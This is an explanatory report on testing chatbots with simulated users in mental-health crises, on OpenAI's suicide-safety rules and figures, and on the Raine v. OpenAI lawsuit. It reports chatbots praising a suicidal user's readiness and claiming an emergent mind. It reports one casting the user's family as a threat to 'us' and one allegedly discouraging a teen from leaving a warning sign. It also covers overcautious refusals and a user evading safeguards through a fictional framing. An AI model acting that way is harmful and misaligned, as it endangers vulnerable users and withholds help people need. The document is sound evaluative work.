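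## Chatbots tested with simulated users in crisis

Clinicians wrote the user's side of every DistressBench conversation in advance, so a chatbot's reply could not change what the user wrote next. Real people may respond to a reply by revealing more, changing the subject or giving up, and a conversation that starts well can still become dangerous. Testers need simulated users that react to the chatbot's replies to see how such conversations develop.

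### What fixed scripts miss

In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) posed as users at rising risk of suicide and gave 29 chatbot apps the same prompts. They based the prompts on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to judge how far suicidal thoughts have progressed. No app responded adequately by the researchers' criteria. Fifteen met a relaxed standard and were rated marginal, and the other 14 were rated inadequate.

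The most common error was giving the wrong emergency number. Many apps gave American numbers to users who had not said where they were, and Science in Poland reports that only slightly more than half gave the correct local number even after the user named a country. Scripted tests can catch this error. They are less useful for judging Pichowicz's proposal that the chatbot should say it cannot help and tell the person to seek professional help immediately, because they don't show how a person would react. That proposal is close to the "hard stop" that McBain and colleagues criticise.

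The same weakness is clearer in a longer script. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary man who sleeps badly, sees few people and gradually becomes psychotic. On day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 advised him to stop talking to it and see a professional. It repeated the advice every day until the end, but the man carried on as though he hadn't read it, whereas a real person might have taken offence, called a doctor or closed the app.

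Because the user's messages are scripted, every model answers exactly the same words, which makes the models easy to compare. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the man as unwell from day 21 but never suggested that he take a break. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models never treated his messages as a clinical matter. A script can show how a chatbot's replies change over a conversation, but each model in this study went through the script only once.

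Human testers can improvise the user's side of the conversation. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had people test chatbots as teenagers might use them, and found that models which handled brief exchanges well missed clues in long ones. But testing with people is slow and expensive, and asking them to act out a suicidal crisis raises ethical questions. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, add that human testers tend to rely on a few strategies that make a chatbot fail quickly, so their tests may not resemble ordinary conversations.

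A second language model can play the user instead. Researchers describe a person to it and tell it to write as that person would. A program passes messages between this model and the chatbot until one side stops or the conversation reaches a set length. Some models play the user badly because their safety training makes them break off to apologise or recommend a helpline. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes trials of seven models for the role, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, partly because it seldom did this.

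Improvised conversations are harder to compare than scripted ones because no two are alike. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) addresses this by fixing when the simulated user's distress increases but leaving the wording open. Each conversation has 16 turns, during which the user moves from no distress to mild distress, then moderate distress, and finally moderate distress with a risk of harm. One version gives each phase four turns. Another keeps the user mildly distressed for eight turns to test whether a slow start makes a model slower to respond.

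### VERA-MH step by step

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) apply the method to suicidal ideation. Most of them work for Spring Health, an American company that sells mental health services. The test measures only whether a chatbot is safe, not whether talking to it helps anyone.

The test uses 100 personas: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The no-risk personas are a control group, and a chatbot should not raise the alarm with them. The developers randomly assigned the other traits, including age, money worries, isolation, access to care and willingness to talk about suicidal thoughts. Language models filled in biographical details and suggested opening lines, and clinicians checked the results.

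A model then plays each persona in two separate conversations of up to 30 turns. Early versions of the simulated users were unrealistic because they wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their own state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told the model to write in the persona's style and to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many simulated users now end the conversation in apparent frustration, which scripted users cannot do.

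Another model, the judge, reads the finished conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. Nearly all the questions are about faults, and they are grouped into five dimensions, with the worst faults first in each. A "yes" settles the dimension's rating, either as "high potential for harm" or as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", and the judge moves on to the next dimension. A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge answers "no" to every question in the dimension. If the user showed no sign of risk, the dimensions are rated "not relevant".

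For example, an invented persona might be a 58-year-old widow at high risk who lives alone, has no therapist and dislikes talking about herself. She asks how to close her husband's bank account. After a dozen messages she mentions that she has stopped sleeping, and later that she sees no point in renewing anything beyond the summer. The chatbot says it is worried about her and writes kindly about grief. It includes the 988 crisis line in a list of 12 services and urges her to call her doctor and her sister. The judge might rate the conversation as follows.

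| Dimension | What decides the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | The chatbot responded to her remark about the summer | Best practice |
| Confirms risk | It never asked whether she was thinking of suicide | High potential for harm |
| Guides to human care | It gave a crisis line and encouraged human contact, but the list was overwhelming | Suboptimal |
| Supportive conversation | It was warm and did not endorse her hopelessness | Best practice |
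| Follows AI boundaries | It never reminded her that it was an AI | Suboptimal |

The reply is considerate, but its second rating is poor because without her answer the chatbot has no basis for choosing between a call tonight and an appointment next week. Each dimension keeps its own rating, so the kindness cannot make up for the omission, whereas it could in DistressBench's weighted total. One drawback for developers is that the chain records only the first fault in each dimension, so correcting it may reveal another.

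### What the raters found and how far they agreed

Belli and colleagues ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report a grid of 20 percentages for each model, one for every combination of dimension and rating, with no overall score. They admit that this makes the models hard to compare, but they argue that developers learn less from a single number about what went wrong and that companies can treat it as a target.

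In a companion study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten personas and 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. They gave a rating of "high potential for harm" 24 per cent of the time and "best practice" 31 per cent.

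These chatbots rarely overlooked the danger, and only 1.5 per cent of the ratings on detection were for failing to respond to signs of risk. On the next dimension, however, 53 per cent of ratings were "high potential for harm" because the chatbot had not asked whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. On guidance to human care, 15 per cent of ratings were for failing to name a specific, working, round-the-clock crisis service. DistressBench found a similar gap between recognising a crisis and offering the right help, but these chatbots went wrong a step earlier, by not finding out how serious the crisis was.

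Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for more than two raters. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81, and three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. As with DistressBench's judges, GPT-4o's higher figure does not make it a better clinician. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, so adding it to the panel is much like adding another clinician.

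This is good agreement for such a subjective task, but the remaining disagreements are often large. In the most common kind, which made up 27.5 per cent of disagreements between clinicians, one chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". The chain of questions probably contributes. If two raters disagree about whether a vague "are you safe?" counts as asking, one stops rating that dimension at the first question, while the other may continue to the top rating.

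The judge models also missed some of the most serious faults. By majority, the clinicians gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". The best judge model caught 90 of these and the worst caught 82, so a company that relied on one judge would miss 15 to 23 per cent of them. Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling the verdicts of several judges.

### How a conversation drifts

Chatbot replies that are harmless and unobjectionable individually can do damage when repeated. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe how this might happen to someone who is depressed. The user says that seeing friends has become pointless, and the chatbot calls the feeling understandable. The user feels understood, withdraws a little further and tells the chatbot, which responds sympathetically again.

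To look for such loops, the researchers combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want from the chatbot, such as reassurance or approval for something risky. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Concerning behaviour tended to increase from turn to turn, even though no conversation lasted more than ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least of it and Grok 4 the most.

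In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) at the City University of New York and King's College London held conversations of 116 turns, far longer than ten-turn tests. A researcher rather than a model played the user, Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who believes that the world is a computer simulation. The team drew on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. They compared five models' responses at the first message, after 50 turns and after the full conversation.

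According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the most dangerous of the chatbots tested. GPT-4o at first denied being conscious but ended by claiming to be a mind that had emerged from its conversations with Lee, the simulated user. When Lee spoke of suicide, Grok praised his clarity and readiness, which the researchers considered advocacy rather than mere agreement. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest and became more cautious as the conversation went on, so long conversations do not inevitably make chatbots less safe.

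Lee asked for a letter explaining his beliefs to his family. Gemini warned him that his family would see a breakdown and try to intervene, and described this as a threat to "us". GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as real, but offered to help with a different letter, in which Lee would tell his family that his thoughts had been frightening him and that he could not cope alone. It is hard to think of a better answer, but a test that counted only refusals and direct answers would have no category for it.

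Tests using real conversations gave similar results to those with Lee, a single invented man whose troubles centre on delusion more than suicide. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 41.1 per cent when the history included another 350 earlier messages.

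### Farewell notes and fiction

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, ran the largest of these simulations. Its evaluation, published in August 2026, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Digital Trends reports that it covered 77 model variants. Chatbots now almost never explicitly encourage suicide, and they are much less likely to reinforce delusions than older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which reinforced them in up to 82 per cent of simulated conversations. Chinese models did worse overall and seldom directed users to human support.

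Most models still helped too readily with farewell notes, stories about suicide and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios reports that replies increasingly mix help and harm, urging the user to seek support and then supplying the text anyway. This is a partial improvement, since older models were more likely to supply the text without expressing concern. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said that during the research a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for the friend, which included predictions of how Schwettmann might react.

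Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter in which a man says goodbye to his daughter before ending his life. The user might be a novelist, or a person at risk who means to sign the letter. Both could word the request identically, so no rule about the words can separate them. Refusing everyone would prevent novelists from getting help with a subject they have always written about, and would turn away people at risk without support. Writing the letter for everyone and adding a helpline number would still give people at risk a suicide note.

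A chatbot can do better by taking account of what the user said earlier, but this has limits. In an invented example, 100 of every 10,000 people who ask for such a letter are at risk, and 60 of those 100 have already written something hopeless in the conversation. So have 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495 people, perhaps because they were trying out their character's voice. Of the 555 users who have given a warning sign, only about 11 per cent are at risk, and another 40 people at risk have given none.

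A chatbot that refused at the first warning sign would therefore be wrong nearly nine times out of ten. It would do better to ask who the letter is for, which a novelist can answer in a few seconds and which gives a person at risk an opening to talk. Some people at risk will claim to be writing a novel, and the chatbot can't check. A sensible rule for when to refuse depends on which mistake does more harm. Under the criterion "Distress should have been apparent", whoever writes the test makes that judgement.

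The chatbot also doesn't know that the persona is at risk, whereas the testers do because they wrote her. If every persona in a test is at risk, a chatbot that refuses every novelist scores highest. A fairer test would include the same request from writers who are not at risk, and would count unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous letters. VERA-MH applies this idea to ordinary conversation with its ten control personas.

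Excessive caution is a fault in existing models. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk, the reverse of good clinical practice. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, cites a study in which only 4 per cent of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based advice on preventing it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that measures against one kind of harm may make another worse.

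### Objections to simulated users

Clinicians found the simulated users in the VERA-MH study only moderately realistic. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.4 for how realistically the users presented their problems and 2.9 for how realistically they wrote. Clinicians' ratings of risk matched the persona's description 72 per cent of the time, and when they differed, the clinician nearly always saw less risk. Their ratings of willingness to disclose matched the description only 37 per cent of the time, which matters because chatbots are most likely to miss risk in reticent users.

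Belli and colleagues reply that nobody knows what the standard of realism should be. Clinicians are used to therapy sessions, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. That is a fair reason to distrust the low ratings, but not evidence that the simulations are realistic.

Other researchers have tried to make the simulated users more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats for Transluce and shared anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more lifelike. *SimAI* (2026) gave each simulated patient a map of how their thoughts, emotions and behaviour trigger one another. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and found them more authentic than those of rival simulators, though this comparison does not show how closely they resemble real patients.

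Stamatis and Hull (2026) object that nobody knows how closely simulated test sets match what people really type, and propose auditing real conversations instead. They examined more than 20,000 conversations from a mental health chatbot. Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, which develops AI for mental health, so the proposal also has a commercial side. Real conversations are better evidence about real users, but they exist only after people have used a product and faced whatever risk it carries. Simulations can find a fault before release, and an audit after release can show how common it is.

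Stereotyping is harder to deal with. A model told to play an old man or a poor woman may produce a caricature, and the risk grows as traits combine. Belli and colleagues leave race out of the personas and withhold the personas' names from the model that plays them. This avoids some caricatures, but it also prevents the test from showing whether a chatbot treats users worse because of their race. The personas mostly reflect life in the United States and write only in English, so a good result is weak evidence that a chatbot would respond well to a user in Warsaw or Delhi.

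VERA-MH also tests only the text that a model produces. It ignores pop-up warnings, timers and handoffs to a human, all of which might make a product safer than its rating suggests, so the rating should not be treated as a verdict on the whole product. Testing the text is still useful because users in crisis read it, and another company may build an app on the same model without those safeguards. Auditors can test the app itself, as in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which criticizes the fact that outsiders must take companies' reports about their users at face value. VERA-MH also tests each conversation separately, so it cannot detect harm that builds over weeks with a chatbot that remembers its users.

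Spring Health wrote the test. It also employed all six clinicians who checked the ratings and trained them on the rubric first. Their agreement shows that trained colleagues can apply the rubric consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might have written a different one. Spring Health sells mental health services, so it stands to gain from a standard that rewards chatbots for sending people to human care. But clinicians with nothing to sell would probably include that standard too.

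Spring Health at least let others inspect its test by publishing the code and rubric, and it invited public comments for 60 days. It did not release the test alongside a product of its own. Few rivals are free of such commercial interests. A senior researcher on Weilnhammer's study works at Microsoft AI, and Axios notes that leading laboratories pay Mpathic to help improve the chatbots it tests.

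Because VERA-MH is open, a company can train its chatbot on the published personas or report only its best run. Companies already have a reason to do this. *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, by epachesky, mentions a wellness app called Flourish that reported the highest VERA-MH score as a sign of its safety. Bentley and colleagues warn against using the test as a comprehensive certificate. A full run costs about $220, so an independent laboratory could afford to check a claim like Flourish's if the company disclosed which version and settings it had used.

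## OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT when a user is suicidal

DistressBench and VERA-MH test chatbots against standards that outsiders wrote. A developer needs its own standard for a good response before it can train a model to give one or count how often the model fails. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its standard in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave.

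### What ChatGPT should offer and refuse

The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a rule for conversations about mental health. ChatGPT should acknowledge the user's feelings without judging or dismissing them, and help the user feel heard instead of trying to fix the problem. When appropriate, it should encourage them to seek more support and direct them to crisis services, ideally local ones. It should not diagnose, recommend a particular treatment, offer unrealistic reassurance or pretend to know what the user is going through. It should also "never change or quit the conversation", which rules out the "hard stop" that McBain and colleagues criticised.

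OpenAI illustrates the rule with an American user who may be about to end their life and says they have let everyone down again. The approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests reaching out to someone the user trusts, and gives the 988 crisis line and a text service. OpenAI also lists three unacceptable replies. One says that the chatbot is not a therapist and then gives the crisis line, another tells the user that life has much to offer, and the last changes the subject.

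OpenAI objects to the reply about not being a therapist, but DistressBench gives credit for that statement, even though both standards are reasonable. OpenAI may object more to the brusque tone than to the disclaimer, but a developer training a model on both standards would still have to decide how the model should open its reply.

VERA-MH's raters might also mark down the approved reply because it never asks whether the user is safe at the moment, even though the rule tells ChatGPT to explore what the user is experiencing. If OpenAI trains its models on examples like this one, they may learn to leave the question out. Failing to ask it was the most serious common fault that Bentley and colleagues found.

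OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) that it trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis services instead. But a request can look harmless without the user's earlier messages. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published a week later, describes training the model to connect such a request with earlier signs of distress. The model should then refuse the dangerous part and answer whatever it safely can.

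The warning signs may also be in an earlier conversation, so OpenAI has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes about those signs. ChatGPT can consult the notes for a limited time, and only when there is a serious safety concern.

### Teenagers and alerts to other people

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18. According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, ChatGPT should put a teenager's safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, and should encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. It should take extra care with suicide, self-harm and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. It should not talk down to teenagers or treat them as adults.

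Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate one other adult as their Trusted Contact, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in, without any details or transcript of the chat.

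OpenAI has been more reluctant to involve the police. In August 2025, its *Helping people when they need it most* said that staff could refer imminent threats against other people to law enforcement, but that the company was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later suggested that it might be reasonable to call the authorities if a young person was seriously discussing suicide and the parents could not be reached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* that November. OpenAI had not released a written policy by then. The Trusted Contact procedure for adults leaves any emergency call to the user or the contact.

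### How OpenAI measured the problem

OpenAI published its first large set of figures on suicidal users on 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

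To produce such estimates, OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing kinds of sensitive conversation and good and bad replies in each. A detection system then flags conversations that seem to fit. OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially. They could change that much because even a low error rate can greatly inflate a count of rare events. If 1,500 of every million users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a detector that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would add nearly 1,000 people to the count.

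More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI improve the model by writing ideal replies, advising on the guides and rating replies from different models. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. OpenAI did not correct these percentages for chance agreement. Kappa, a measure that does, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician approved half of the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each approved 80 per cent.

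OpenAI compared the GPT-5 model it released on 15 August with a retrained version from 3 October. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds results from tests for content the company's policies forbid.

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult suicide and self-harm conversations: complies with the desired behaviour | 77% | 91% |
| Self-harm, intent: no forbidden content | 87.4% | 93.3% |
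| Self-harm, instructions: no forbidden content | 80.5% | 89.0% |

In the difficult conversations, the share of replies that broke the rules fell by about three fifths, from 23 to 9 per cent. On the instructions test, the share of replies with forbidden content fell by less than half, and the retrained model still failed in 11 per cent of cases. OpenAI chose cases that its models handled badly, so these percentages greatly overstate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing versions.

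Language models did the grading in all three tests, so the 91 per cent is the share of replies that an automated grader accepted under OpenAI's own guides. Clinicians disagree with one another about roughly one reply in four, so they could easily arrive at a different figure.

Clinicians judged 630 replies on suicide and self-harm and found 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. heise's *ChatGPT* notes that the automated test used a different earlier model for comparison and that OpenAI does not explain why. That model, the August version of GPT-5, is newer than GPT-4o, so users who already had it can't assume that the October update halved the number of bad replies.

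### How many failures a small rate leaves

OpenAI estimates that the October update made ChatGPT fail 65 per cent less often in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not publish the failure rate before or after the update, though that is the most relevant figure for users.

The number of users makes even a low rate important. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* multiplies 0.15 per cent by the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI claims, which gives 1.35 million people a week. If each of them has one conversation about suicide in that week, various failure rates would have these results:

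| Failure rate | Failures a week | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,500 | 702,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 70,200 |
| 0.01% | 135 | 7,020 |

A 65 per cent reduction would leave 4,725 failures a week if the original failure rate was 1 per cent, and 47,250 if it was 10 per cent. Most failures would not lead to a death, since a reply can break OpenAI's rules by being a little dismissive or by omitting a helpline. But the table shows why a company with this many users needs to keep improving even after it reaches a 99 per cent success rate.

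The results from May 2026 have the same gap. OpenAI reports that its work on context improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. When the danger signs were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Without the starting rate, a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90, and a model that responds safely 90 per cent of the time is far safer than one that does so 60 per cent of the time. The gain is still welcome, because OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

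OpenAI also scored the safety summaries on a five-point scale in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal because of a remark they never made, or to overlook something they said. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, so the summaries do not seem to make ChatGPT noticeably worse for people who are not at risk.

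### Privacy, autonomy and rescue

NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, using a popular prompt that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how bad things were. ChatGPT recommended professional help, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called.

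Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided more in other people and might still be alive. One case can't establish that, but it does show that a user can get much of the recommended advice from a chatbot and still tell no one else that she is suicidal. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, argues that someone who intends to die needs a person trained to assess the risk and connect them to care, and that chatbots do not make this connection.

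The case for privacy is that some people may stop mentioning suicide to a chatbot if they expect it to alert their family. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, and that a free chatbot that is always available and doesn't judge them has an obvious appeal. If they stopped confiding in it, they would lose whatever help it gives, and OpenAI couldn't detect the danger.

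OpenAI tries to reconcile privacy and rescue through Trusted Contact, which asks users for consent in advance. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside's organisation ran focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, and participants liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. An alert that someone has agreed to in advance respects their autonomy more than one that a company imposes. Users can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis, so the earlier decision does not bind them.

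But a system that relies on consent protects only the people who give it. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR (2026) that people seriously considering suicide often believe others would be better off without them. She doubts that a prompt from a chatbot can overcome that belief, particularly in someone who has never told anyone. Rottenberg, who hid her thoughts from everyone close to her, might well have declined to name a contact.

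Many users may never learn that the Trusted Contact feature exists. When NPR checked in September 2026, neither its reporter nor her editor had been notified of it, and ChatGPT did not mention it to a colleague who opened a new account. When asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT first suggested that the user was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in distress who is typing. The company said that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

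Wilcox would prefer to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. That seems right, since doctors' surgeries already ask patients for an emergency contact, and anyone who objects could leave the field blank. OpenAI would still have to decide how readily to send alerts. Human review should prevent some false alarms, but it exposes a very private situation to strangers. It also takes time, and an hour may be too long for someone in immediate danger.

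OpenAI gives protection more weight for teenagers than for adults. Adults usually have a stronger claim to make their own decisions, and the February edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts users' freedom first among its general principles, followed by minimising harm. Parents are also responsible for their children in a way that an adult's friends are not. The argument for alerting parents is weaker when a parent is causing the distress, because the teenager may have chosen a chatbot to avoid that parent. Withholding the transcript reduces the risk of alerting such a parent but does not remove it.

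### Warmth, dependence and dangerous information

ChatGPT has to be warm enough for a suicidal person to keep talking, but not so engaging that it replaces other people. The October Model Spec forbids ChatGPT from building a relationship with the user that undermines their desire or capacity for human relationships. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on its models can override it. For instance, if a user talks about dropping all their friends, ChatGPT may sympathise but should point out that this could leave them lonelier.

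OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Experts cited by The Decoder warn that chatbots can encourage emotional dependence and reinforce harmful thoughts, especially in people with a history of mental health problems. On OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, compliance rose from 50 to 97 per cent after retraining.

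The remedies can conflict. OpenAI wants ChatGPT never to abandon a conversation about mental health, but ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. A reminder that might help someone who has been chatting about work all evening may seem like a rejection to someone who has just disclosed a suicide plan.

The same information can help one user and endanger another. Rein and colleagues cite research showing that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. But Reiley was furious that ChatGPT had answered her daughter's requests for medical advice as though it were a qualified professional. OpenAI's approach of answering the safe part of a request is better than refusing everything, because ChatGPT can withhold dangerous details and still respond to the person's distress. But this approach requires recognising which part is dangerous, and Transluce's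 simulations suggest that most chatbots still do this poorly with farewell notes.

### What outsiders found

Independent tests matter because OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the test cases and published the results. General benchmarks for medical AI are of little use for this. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that self-harm and suicidal ideation together made up less than 0.7 per cent of the queries in the benchmarks it examined. Only 9 of the 73 queries about suicidal ideation came from benchmarks built around conversation.

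The most worrying independent result comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it short descriptions of patients and asked how urgently each needed care. They also recorded when it showed a "Help is available" banner linking to 988.

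In one description, a 27-year-old man had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had a method in mind and wanted help. The researchers wrote 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether friends had played down the symptoms. The banner appeared every time. When they added normal results from blood tests and other examinations to all 16, the banner never appeared, although the patient was in no less danger.

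The banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients. It appeared for only one of six descriptions in which the patient had a method in mind, but more reliably for a patient who had not thought of one. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk".

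In every version, with or without the banner, ChatGPT Health advised the man to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered an acceptable answer. But the banner directs people to someone they can talk to immediately, which a person in crisis may need more than an appointment. OpenAI's automated tests grade the text of replies, so they could miss a fault in the banner.

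The study tested only one version of the service at one time, with written descriptions instead of real conversations, and 14 descriptions are too few to estimate how often the banner fails in general use. The researchers also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels of urgency, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that an evaluation's format affects how many errors it finds. That is a serious objection to the study's findings on urgency, but it can't explain why adding normal test results made the banner disappear, because the format was the same with and without them.

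*Large language models for late-life depression*, a later comparison published in September 2026, assessed whole replies. It reports that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 replies, Google's Gemini in 8, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4. ChatGPT's 40 per cent is far below the 91 per cent in OpenAI's own test, but the two tests used different cases and definitions of success. OpenAI uses its mental health evaluations internally, so outsiders cannot run the same test to find out how much of the difference is due to how success was defined.

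## Lawsuits over deaths and laws requiring crisis protocols

Courts can make a developer change how its chatbot treats suicidal users or pay compensation for a death, whereas outside testers can only criticise. Since 2024, bereaved families have asked courts to do both. Legislatures have begun to require companies to plan for a crisis before anyone dies. Judges mostly have to work with rules that predate chatbots, so much of the argument so far has been about which rules apply.

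### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed later, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about suicide. By April he was having more than 300 chats a day. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, offered to draft a farewell note and told him that he did not owe his parents his survival. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to leave it.

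The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the chats continued. Orlins repeats these figures in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a campaigning newsletter.

The Raines rely on several legal theories, including defective design, which means that a product is unsafe even when it works as its maker intended. In California, a jury can find a design defect if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. In weighing the risks, jurors can consider whether a safer design was feasible. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes an allegation on this point, that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations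 about self-harm in the same way.

Failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew of or could have known of. Negligence means the company did not take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a family does not have to prove negligence. The Raines also sue for their own loss and bring the claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

In their complaint, the Raines treat ChatGPT's early practice of refusing to discuss self-harm as the safe design, and blame OpenAI for replacing it with rules that kept the conversation going. Many clinicians would disagree. McBain and colleagues think a chatbot wastes an opportunity when it gives a helpline number and ends the exchange. A jury could therefore find for the Raines on a standard that suicide prevention specialists reject, although nobody would defend the replies quoted in the complaint.

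OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company says Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. According to Orlins, OpenAI also argues in its reply that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards by saying he was creating a character. OpenAI accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively, but the public cannot check this because the logs it filed are sealed.

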